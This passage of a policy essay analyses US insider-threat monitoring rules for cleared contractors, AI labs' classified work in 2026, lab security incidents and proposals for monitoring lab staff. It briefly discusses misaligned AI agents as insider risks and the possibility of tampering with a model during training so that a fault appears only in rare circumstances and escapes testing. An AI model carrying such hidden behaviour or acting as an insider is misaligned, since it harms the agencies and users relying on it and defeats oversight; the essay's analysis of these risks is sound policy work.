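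During an official government review or investigation, the company must also arrange private interviews with employees during working hours and hand over relevant records on request. These include personnel files, supervisors' files, and security, cybersecurity and human resources records that bear on insider threats. If someone is under investigation, the government can request any other record about them that the company controls, including records it stores elsewhere.

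This is the broadest power in the rule, and it reaches beyond people who currently hold clearances. The section refers to "present or former employees and others", such as consultants and visitors. Officials investigating lost secrets could therefore ask for an uncleared employee's records, for example if someone had sent a classified document to that employee's ordinary email account. The main limit is that a request must be linked to a review or investigation, so the section does not authorize officials to collect every employee's files in case they become useful.

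DCSA also visits companies for security reviews, usually with notice, though it can arrive unannounced. Its staff may examine employees and all areas and containers under the company's control, but must try to avoid unnecessary intrusion into personal belongings. A company representative must be present if they search containers not approved for classified material.

Continuous vetting, which runs automated record checks on people with clearances, also covers contractor staff. It is expanding through Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new criminal history records matching fingerprints on file. DCSA is enrolling contractor staff in phases, starting with those whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018.

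The employer may learn little about the results of vetting. The government tells a company when it denies, suspends or revokes an employee's eligibility, and the company must immediately cut off the employee's access. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have pressed DCSA for data on how it manages and resolves alerts, and that the agency was gathering more information in response. A company's security officer may check an employee's clearance questionnaire for completeness but may not share its contents within the company or use them for anything else.

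Contractor employees have some protection when the government seeks to deny or revoke their clearances, because the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals must first review the government's written statement of reasons. The office's director told the March 2026 meeting that it had reviewed 1,024 statements over the past year and rejected 90, or about 9 percent, as factually or legally inaccurate. He also said that 98 percent of all clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

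### Monitoring data and the question of a live feed

The rule requires companies to create and protect monitoring logs but not to stream them to the government, and none of these powers lets the government watch employees' activity on company computers live. Continuous vetting is the only channel that runs all the time, and it uses records from outside the company. Data about computer use could still reach the government in several ways.

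| Route | What triggers it | What it could reveal about computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Company report | Adverse information or a loss of secrets | The company's account of what the employee did |
| Records request | An official review or investigation | Stored logs and other cybersecurity records |
| Security review | DCSA's schedule, or a surprise visit | Probably logs from the classified systems under review |
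| Forensic access | A reportable cyber incident at a defense contractor | Equipment and data needed to establish whether Pentagon information was stolen |
| Continuous vetting | A new entry in government or public records | Nothing directly |

A live feed would let officials search for misconduct that nobody had yet suspected. Under the rule, the company usually sees the data first and decides whether it amounts to a concern. That gives employees some privacy from the government, but the government must rely on the company to report even a valuable engineer whose removal might delay a contract. Stored logs reduce the difference between this arrangement and a live feed over time, because an investigator who asks for a year of records can reconstruct much of what the feed would have shown.

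The distinction also doesn't apply when a contractor's employee uses a government network. The Pentagon runs SIPRNet, for instance, and can monitor it whether the user is a soldier or a contractor. Some contractor staff now use portable kits to connect to SIPRNet from home. Individual contracts and guidance from the overseeing agency can add requirements, so a company doing intelligence work might have to share more than the NISPOM requires.

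How companies and agencies share insider threat information could change. In March 2026 an ODNI official said that a policy on "covered insider threat information" was nearly ready for the director to sign. Industry representatives said it had been stuck for more than three years. The minutes do not describe what companies and agencies would have to exchange.

### Reviews and penalties

DCSA's main power over a company is its control of the facility clearance. If DCSA finds serious problems, it can invalidate the clearance. The company then cannot bid for or receive new classified contracts, but it can continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees. If the company cannot or will not protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A company that refuses to take part in a review also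 risks its clearance.

Revocation could ruin a company that depends on classified contracts, but it would be a much weaker threat to one that earns most of its money from ordinary customers. The government might also hesitate to use it against the only supplier of something it needs. Invalidation is more practical in such cases because it can put pressure on the company without stopping current work.

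GAO found that in fiscal year 2025, DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities. A violation occurs when someone breaks the rules in a way that could reasonably lead to the loss of classified information, while a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Executive Gov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (2026) reported that nearly 60 percent of the violations were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. The NISPOM does not require user activity monitoring on unclassified systems.

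These figures do not measure how well companies detect insiders. Companies report some violations themselves, so a high count could mean poor security or honest reporting.

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, and Pentagon guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. Even on the slower schedule, it would need to do about

12,500 × (12 ÷ 18) ≈ 8,300 reviews a year

It did little more than half that number. At the 2025 pace, the average facility would have a review about every 2.7 years. DCSA can schedule reviews by risk, so a possessing facility with many classified systems may see inspectors more often than a small consultancy that stores nothing. A company might still go for long periods with only its own annual inspection to reveal that its insider threat program was written down but mostly not carried out.

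Staffing partly explains the gap. DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal 2025, 76 more than the year before, but more than half of the new staff went to headquarters. The field workforce was only slightly larger than in 2021. GAO also held 12 focus groups with regional staff. In every group, participants criticized a center that DCSA set up in 2019 to take some work off its regional offices by overseeing companies whose employees access classified information outside their company's own facilities. They said the center had too few people and did little to reduce risk.

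GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess the center and give regional staff better tools for analyzing risk. The Pentagon agreed, and in August 2026 it gave GAO a plan for one of the recommendations. The plan includes new risk-based timelines for security reviews, and the Pentagon aims to finish that work by the end of September 2027.

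## Would an AI lab with classified contracts come under this monitoring?

DCSA has cleared Anthropic, an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models). Several of its competitors have also agreed to put models on classified networks. This work does not bring most of the labs' staff under government monitoring, because the duty to monitor applies to classified systems, and labs build and test their models mainly on their own company networks.

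### The labs' classified work in late 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office.

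The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, two tiers in the Pentagon's scheme for cloud computing. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 systems hold information up to the secret level. Level 7 is for more sensitive systems.

Anthropic is missing from the list, although NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that it was the first leading lab whose models officials could use on classified networks. The table compares the main labs' arrangements.

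| Lab | Models on classified networks | Who operates them there | Clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, which the Pentagon is removing | Contractors such as Palantir, with cloud providers | A top secret facility clearance and some cleared staff |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT models | A cloud service, with OpenAI running its own safety checks | Cleared engineers and researchers; probably a facility clearance |
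| xAI | Grok | Palantir's system in at least one case | The Pentagon's announcement gives no details |
| Google | Agreement announced in May 2026 | The announcement gives no details | The announcement gives no details |

Anthropic's arrangement is the best documented because the facts came out in the company's lawsuit against the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats it as undisputed that DCSA granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on platforms that Anthropic's partners run.

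Anthropic only supplies the model, either to the Pentagon or to the main contractor. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Once they have installed it, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores users' requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Some Anthropic staff hold clearances. AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*, a secondhand account of a company executive's sworn declaration, reports that Anthropic personnel go through government vetting for access to classified information. This cannot apply to all staff, because agencies sponsor only people whose work requires access.

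OpenAI chose a design that gives its staff a larger part in running the models. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would deploy its models only through the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it runs itself. The stack includes classifiers (programs that check how people are using a model), which OpenAI can update. The company also promised that cleared engineers would work alongside the government and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as NSA, would need a separate agreement.

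OpenAI's statement does not name the cloud service. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported in February that the company was not yet on the Amazon cloud the government uses, though it had just announced a partnership with Amazon.

OpenAI's job advertisements suggest that it has, or is seeking, a facility clearance. The *Head of Industrial Security* would manage clearances with DCSA and set up insider threat programs "for cleared employees". The advertisement for a *Program Manager, Industrial Security* refers to "multiple accredited facilities", and the *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* role covers work with compartmented intelligence and special access programs. A company would have little use for these roles without a clearance. However, the advertisements do not establish how much of this work OpenAI has finished.

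Less is public about the other labs. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that military users had tried newer ChatGPT models and Grok in Maven, a system made by the data-analysis company Palantir. SpaceX has launched military satellites for years and must have employees with security clearances, but that doesn't show whether any of xAI's engineers are among them.

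The May announcement committed the eight companies to provide "resources" for deployment but did not specify whether that meant software, computers or people. Officials also gave no timetable or contract values and did not name the models that would be deployed first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). In July, Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it used these tools. Suppliers and methods vary between military systems, as Vincent notes, so a full account of one deployment would not show who runs the others.

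### The designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon is dropping Anthropic over a dispute about contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose sensitive government systems to sabotage or spying.

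The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under one of them, a defense procurement law, was unlawful. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to order military contractors to stop all business with the company. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

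In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Defense Department work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

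The outcome may come too late to affect the Pentagon's existing classified work with Claude. Michael said on September 10 that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of that work to other models and would finish by the end of the month.

Both designations concern procurement, not Anthropic's facility clearance, and there is no public sign that DCSA has withdrawn the clearance. While Anthropic keeps it, the company must run an insider threat program for its cleared staff, even if the Pentagon no longer uses Claude. The clearance could lapse if nobody needs Anthropic to have access to classified information. But the California court cited news reports from April that NSA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, so some of the company's national security work may have continued.

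### Does classified work bring a lab's staff under monitoring?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. To put its models on classified networks, a lab needs access to classified information, so it must have a facility clearance.
2. A cleared company must run an insider threat program.
3. The monitoring this program requires covers the systems on which the lab's staff use the models.
4. The government sees the results.

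If all four premises were true, researchers at a lab that took a classified contract would face much the same scrutiny as intelligence analysts do. Only the premise about the insider threat program is true without much qualification.

### When a lab needs a clearance

A lab could supply a model for a classified network without seeing any classified information, by giving the model's files to a cleared contractor to install and run. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its files, so the government would not need to involve the developer.

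Anthropic's part in deployment is nearly this small, yet the company has a clearance. A clearance requires a sponsor and work that involves classified information, so some agency or contractor must have concluded that Anthropic's staff needed access. The most likely reason is technical support. If Claude garbled its summary of a secret report, an engineer might have to read both to find out why. The court order describes Anthropic as responding to the Pentagon's feedback and requests when the department evaluates a model, and some of that feedback could be classified.

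OpenAI offers support that requires access. Its engineers need clearances to help military users with classified work or to maintain safety checks on a classified cloud. The first premise is therefore probably true of both labs because of the support they provide. It need not be true of a lab that supplies a model and leaves the rest to others.

### Whom the insider threat program covers

The second premise holds even for a lab with very little classified business, because eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* makes no exception for such companies. A lab could ask DCSA to waive a requirement, but it would have to explain why complying was impractical, propose other measures and say how long the waiver should last.

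But the program has to cover only cleared personnel, so a lab with 4,000 employees, 100 of them cleared, could leave out the other 3,900.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that the contractor rule defines insiders as "personnel", so an AI agent with access to secret files does not count as one either.

### Which computers the lab must monitor

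The argument fails at the third premise because the duty to monitor covers "any classified IT system", in the NRC's words, and not a company's other networks.

The monitoring requirement depends on the network where a model runs. It applies when a military analyst uses a lab's model on a classified cloud. It does not apply when a researcher in San Francisco tests the same model, or a more powerful one that the lab has not released, on the lab's own network.

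Suppose the 100 cleared employees in the example spent a quarter of their working time on classified systems. The share of the lab's total working time under required monitoring would be

(100 × 0.25) ÷ 4,000 ≈ 0.6 percent

The real figure for any lab is unknown, but it would be small wherever classified work was a sideline.

Many government uses of AI do not involve classified systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, is unclassified and had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover unclassified data. A lab that worked only at those levels would not need a facility clearance for the work, and the contractor rule would not require it to monitor anyone.

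One way the monitoring could spread further into a lab is for a model itself to become classified. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic announcement as evidence that developers have used Pentagon data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected material. They do not say that the data was classified. If a lab trained a model on classified documents, the government would probably treat the model as classified too, because it might reproduce them. Any computer holding the model would then need approval as a classified system, and the lab would have to monitor the staff who used that computer.

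A contract could also require more than the general rule does. If a lab's classified contract involves controlled unclassified information, DCSA can use a security review to check how the lab protects that information, provided it has told the lab what criteria it will use. Government inspectors would then be checking the safeguards on an unclassified network, but the provision does not require the lab to record what its employees do there.

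The most important qualification is that cleared employees' conduct on the company network still matters to the insider threat program. If a lab already logs downloads of its unreleased models, and the logs show that a cleared engineer copied one to a personal drive, the program would have to take that into account. The rule does not require the lab to create such logs, but logs the lab keeps for its own reasons can become security information about a cleared person. A lab with strict internal security would therefore have much more to report than one that logged little.

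### What the government would see

The fourth premise is true on a network an agency runs, but on a lab's own classified system the government has to get the logs from the lab.

Cloud services complicate this question. Suppose military analysts and a lab's engineers both use a model on a classified cloud that a private company operates. The military can monitor its own terminals, but the cloud company controls the servers and the lab may run the safety checks, so all three could have records of the same session. They would need to agree on who monitors whom, but most of the labs' agreements are not public.

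OpenAI's arrangement may also lead the company to monitor government employees. The company wrote that its design would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon stayed within agreed limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. To do so, its software or cleared staff would have to examine what government employees asked the models to do. Anthropic does not see what Claude Gov's users ask and relied on contract terms to enforce its limits.

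The rules support the narrower conclusion that cleared lab employees are monitored while they use classified systems, and that the government either collects the records itself or can obtain them from the lab.

### Five cases

The table shows what the contractor rule requires or allows in five situations that could arise at the same lab. Police and prosecutors could also use subpoenas and search warrants, as they could at any company.

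| Case | Who monitors | What they record | What the government may ask the lab for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared engineer at an agency site | The agency, or whoever runs its network | Potentially keystrokes, screens and files, including everything she types to a model | Personnel and security records; it already has the monitoring data |
| Cleared researcher using a classified system at the lab | The lab | At least logs of activity, and more if the government's security controls require it | Logs and other records, during a review or investigation |
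| Uncleared researcher using an unreleased model on the company network | Nobody under this rule, though the lab may choose to | Whatever the lab decides | Records and an interview, if an official review or investigation involves her |
| Executive excluded from classified access | Nobody under this rule, though the lab may choose to | Whatever the lab decides | The board's exclusion resolution; other records if an investigation involves him |
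| Separate cleared subsidiary | The subsidiary, on any classified systems it has | The same as at any cleared company | The subsidiary's records, and possibly some that its parent holds |

Suppose a lab sends an engineer to a military headquarters two days a week to fix a tool that summarizes secret reports. Like other contractor staff inside a government facility, she must follow the host agency's procedures for protecting classified information. She also works on the host's network, where monitoring software could capture her conversations with the model as ordinary typed text, along with images of the reports on her screen.

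She would probably attract more attention than most users. She might need administrator privileges to repair the tool, and the Snowden and Perez-Lugones cases gave agencies reason to watch contractors with such access. Much of her normal work, such as opening many unrelated reports to see where the summaries go wrong, would look like collecting secrets. The agency would need to know what her job involved to interpret its records of her activity.

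The agency holds the records of her activity, so the lab that employs her might learn of a problem only when the agency suspends her access. On the other three days, when she uses her laptop at the lab, the agency does not record what she does, but the lab must still report adverse information about her.

A second employee might work on a classified system in a locked room at the lab's headquarters, testing a model's answers against secret reports about foreign weapons. In this case, the lab has to do the monitoring. It must appoint a security manager for the system who is cleared for the most sensitive information on it and technically competent for a system of that complexity. The competence requirement could be demanding at an AI lab.

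Any cleared company has a reason not to report a valuable engineer. That reason could be stronger at an AI lab, because few researchers are likely to have both a top secret clearance and the skills to improve a leading model.

Officials could examine the logs during inspections. OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, an advertisement for a security job in Washington, lists support for "all federal inspections, audits, and incident investigations" as a duty. OpenAI's advertisement for a special programs manager also describes security roles that the government customer designates, so an agency that shares compartmented intelligence may supervise the work more closely than DCSA would. The advertisements suggest that OpenAI has or is building rooms for classified work, but they do not establish that it runs its own classified computer system.

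Most of a lab's staff, including nearly all employees who are not US citizens, have no security clearance. One of these researchers might spend her day testing a model more capable than anything on the Pentagon's networks, but the rule does not require anyone to record what she does on the company network, because she has no clearance and the network is not classified.

The gap matters because the government says it fears what AI suppliers might do. In the appeals court's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani. The government had also argued that Anthropic posed a security risk because it employed foreign nationals, AIChief reports. Someone tampering with a model would most likely do it during training, on the company network. An employee could therefore affect what happens on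 a classified network without logging in to it, and user activity monitoring on that network would show only the model's users.

The government protects against this by testing. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and cloud providers give it tasks that resemble real ones and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. This should expose crude tampering, but it would be less reliable at catching a fault that appeared only in rare circumstances, since testers cannot try everything. The same is true of testing other labs' models. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

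Officials could still investigate the uncleared researcher if, for example, a cleared colleague emailed her a secret document by mistake. Investigators could then ask for a private interview with her and for the lab's logs of what she did with the email. The rule requires the lab to cooperate but does not require her to answer questions.

An executive whom the board has formally excluded from classified information has no account on a classified system, so he leaves no monitoring records there. The insider threat program does not have to cover him. His ordinary email might show that he was pressing cleared staff to cut corners, but the rule would not require anyone to check it.

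The lab might have difficulty excluding its most powerful people, since the board must declare that they are not in a position to harm its classified work. That declaration would be hard to make about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who spent three months exchanging draft contract language with Michael in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. It is not publicly known whether he has a clearance or an exclusion, or how DCSA has handled the leaders of other labs.

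If DCSA required such a person to get a clearance, the insider threat program and continuous vetting would cover him. But the lab would still not have to record his computer use if he never used the classified system in the locked room.

A lab could put its classified work in a separate subsidiary. OpenAI Public Sector LLC is a possible example. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* reported in 2025 that this subsidiary would carry out the contract, mostly in the Washington area. A copy of another OpenAI job advertisement mentions accredited facilities and staff clearances in connection with "OpenAI Public Sector" projects. Neither source makes clear whether the subsidiary, its parent or both have a facility clearance.

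If the subsidiary alone had a facility clearance, only it would have to run an insider threat program. The parent's researchers could train the models under the parent's own rules, while the subsidiary's staff installed and supported them on classified networks. If the parent were also cleared and the two shared a program, the official in charge would have to give the government a plan for running it across the group.

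The separation might be less complete in practice. The subsidiary's employees would probably use the parent's email, payroll and personnel systems. The government can ask for records in the possession of the contractor "or the contractor's representatives", and a parent that managed its subsidiary's personnel files could arguably count as a representative. An investigator looking into a subsidiary employee could then ask for those files. The rule leaves unclear whether the investigator could also request everything else the parent's network had recorded about that employee.

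A subsidiary also works only if the people who need access to secrets work for it. OpenAI promised to involve cleared safety and alignment researchers, and researchers who understand a model well enough to explain its failures probably help train it. The lab could transfer a few of them to the subsidiary, which would put them under the subsidiary's insider threat program. Or it could keep them at the parent and seek a clearance for the parent as well. The program would then have to cover the parent's cleared staff, but still not their uncleared colleagues.

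## Should similar monitoring cover AI lab staff outside classified work?

A lab can monitor its uncleared researchers as closely as employment law and its own policies allow. The largest labs have started to do so, mainly because they expect foreign governments to recruit their employees or plant agents among them.

### What labs do by choice

Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director.

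Some precautions are physical. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and it keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Government programs have the same elements, but Anthropic's description doesn't specify what the company records, who reads the records or whether any outsider tests the system. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. A background check at hiring may catch an impostor, but it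 can't detect pressure that begins later. Agencies moved to continuous vetting for much the same reason.

Management decides how strong a voluntary program is. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. SIPRNet had the same weakness when Manning searched it. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

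OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not hold its model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. In August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, one source said. The sources were anonymous, but they and the company agree that a large shared repository existed and differ mainly on how much it exposed.

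### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the complaint against him. Around September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to use the room.

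The complaint also alleges that he entered the room on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that, the same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors say he had earlier used an internal tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. AsiaOne describes another court filing, which alleges that he looked for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and adds that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports a later allegation that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

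No court has found that any of this is true. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications, but not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. He pleaded not guilty in November and faces up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Officials described the case more broadly, with FBI Director Kash Patel speaking of an attempt to capture discussions of "super intelligence technology". To support this, the complaint describes what executives usually discussed in the room, but that does not establish what the device recorded.

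The two sides also interpreted his family's travel differently. Prosecutors said that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and that after the airline booking fell through, a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight. His lawyer said the service member was the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

A judge first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24, the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. He must pay half, and three longtime friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors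 replied that the defense wrongly assumed the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia. The bail decision does not determine whether Alfozan is guilty of the charge.

The case is weak evidence for user activity monitoring, even if every allegation is true. A microphone behind a television leaves no trace on an employee's computer, and OpenAI's staff found the device without such monitoring. Software could have logged the questions about rooms and calendars, but many employees ask such questions, and these became suspicious only after the recorder was found. Investigators likewise checked Reality Winner's print record only after they learned of the leak. The alleged Dropbox uploads are a better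 example of what monitoring might catch, but an ordinary rule about transfers to outside storage could have flagged them without recording keystrokes.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers told Nextgov AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information. That advice fits an earlier case more closely than the bugging case. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential AI files while secretly working for companies in China. Narrower access would have reduced the number of files he could reach, and a log of bulk copying might have raised an alarm.

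### Legal routes to compulsory monitoring

The rule for cleared contractors does not cover most lab staff, so the government would need another way to require monitoring of them. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Route | Status | Does it mention insider programs or staff monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Available now, for labs that want the contract | They can require either |
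| Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act | Law, but it reaches labs only through Pentagon standards and contracts | It names insider threats; it does not order labs to record staff activity |
| White House order and industry accord | Announced in September 2026 | Unclear |
| Export controls on foreign staff | In force for listed technologies; wider use at labs would need new controls | They restrict access and do not by themselves require monitoring |
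| Congressional framework with resident examiners | A proposal from November 2026, with no named sponsor | No |
| Classifying the models | Possible only if the government has a sufficient stake in the model | It would trigger the existing monitoring rules |

Contracts are the quickest way to require monitoring because an agency can add terms without a new law. The agency could require a lab to monitor everyone who can alter a model the agency buys, cleared or not. But the lab can turn the contract down. Anthropic put its Pentagon business at risk over two limits on how the military could use Claude, and another lab might take as firm a stand on its employees' records.

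Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, comes closest to addressing this subject. It directs the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it acquires, covering the companies that develop or host it. The framework has to address risks from those companies' workforces, including insider threats. The Pentagon can then add the standards to its contracting rules.

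The standards could cover more of a lab's staff than the contractor rule does, because they depend on what the Pentagon buys, not on who holds a clearance. An uncleared researcher who trains a model for the Pentagon could come under them. How much monitoring they would require depends largely on the details the Pentagon sets, since a lab could "address" insider threats with a training course or by recording every screen.

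The White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies at the end of September 2026. When the government announced Alfozan's arrest two weeks later, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, credited Trump with creating a "Super Intelligence Force". It is unclear whether the order or the accord covers labs' insider threat programs. Either would be a weak way to make a lab run such a program. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a President generally needs a statute or a contract to impose duties on a private company. An accord depends on the companies choosing to follow it.

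Secrecy makes these arrangements harder to judge. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, described a new government process for advanced AI whose details were largely confidential. In October, Democrats were pressing the White House about an AI framework that was still secret (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Hiding the details of a lab's defenses from spies makes sense. But federal agencies must at least use banners and signed agreements to tell employees that someone may be recording them, and a secret arrangement might not require that notice.

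Export controls already affect some foreign employees. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, which may require a license. Permanent residents are exempt. A lab covered by such a control would have to keep some researchers away from some files, and would probably log access to show compliance. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. To protect lab research more widely with these controls, the government would have to choose which methods and code to list, and the controls would not address theft by US citizens.

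In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under this duty, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A lab might offer its insider program as part of that proof. In October, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) announced six principles for legislation from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

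The most detailed proposal is the November document *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. It names no sponsor, and a title similar to Cantwell's is not enough to attribute it to her. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels within six months and set safeguards for each level. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse. To judge protection from theft, they would almost certainly have to ask how the lab monitors its own staff. But the framework does not mention insider threat programs or staff monitoring, so Congress would have to decide how much employee data the examiners could see.

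Classifying the models would have the largest effect, because everyone who used them would need a clearance and come under the existing monitoring rules. But the executive order that has governed classification since 2009 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A model that a company built with its own money for its own customers would usually not qualify. Nuclear weapons design is different because a statute makes it secret even when a private person comes up with it. Congress could pass a similar statute for AI, but a lab could not sell a classified model to the public, so the approach makes sense only for models nobody intends to release.

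### The case for extension

The argument for requiring labs to monitor uncleared staff runs as follows:

1. Someone who stole or altered a lab's most capable models could do serious harm to national security.
2. Employees without clearances are able to do this.
3. Labs left to themselves will spend less on preventing it than the danger justifies.
4. Monitoring like that on classified networks would prevent enough harm to be worth its costs.
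5. The government should therefore require it for staff who can reach those models.

Officials accept that the models matter. Patel called the protection of American AI one of the FBI's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and the Pentagon defended its designation of Anthropic by saying the company might manipulate Claude. Uncleared employees have the opportunity to compromise models because they do most of the work of building them.

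The claim that labs will spend too little rests on incentives. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. An invented example shows why this could be a rational choice for a company and a bad one for the country. Suppose stronger monitoring costs a lab $60 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a major theft from 5 percent to 3 percent. A theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The expected yearly benefits would be

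to the lab: 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million

to everyone, including the lab: 0.02 × $22 billion = $440 million

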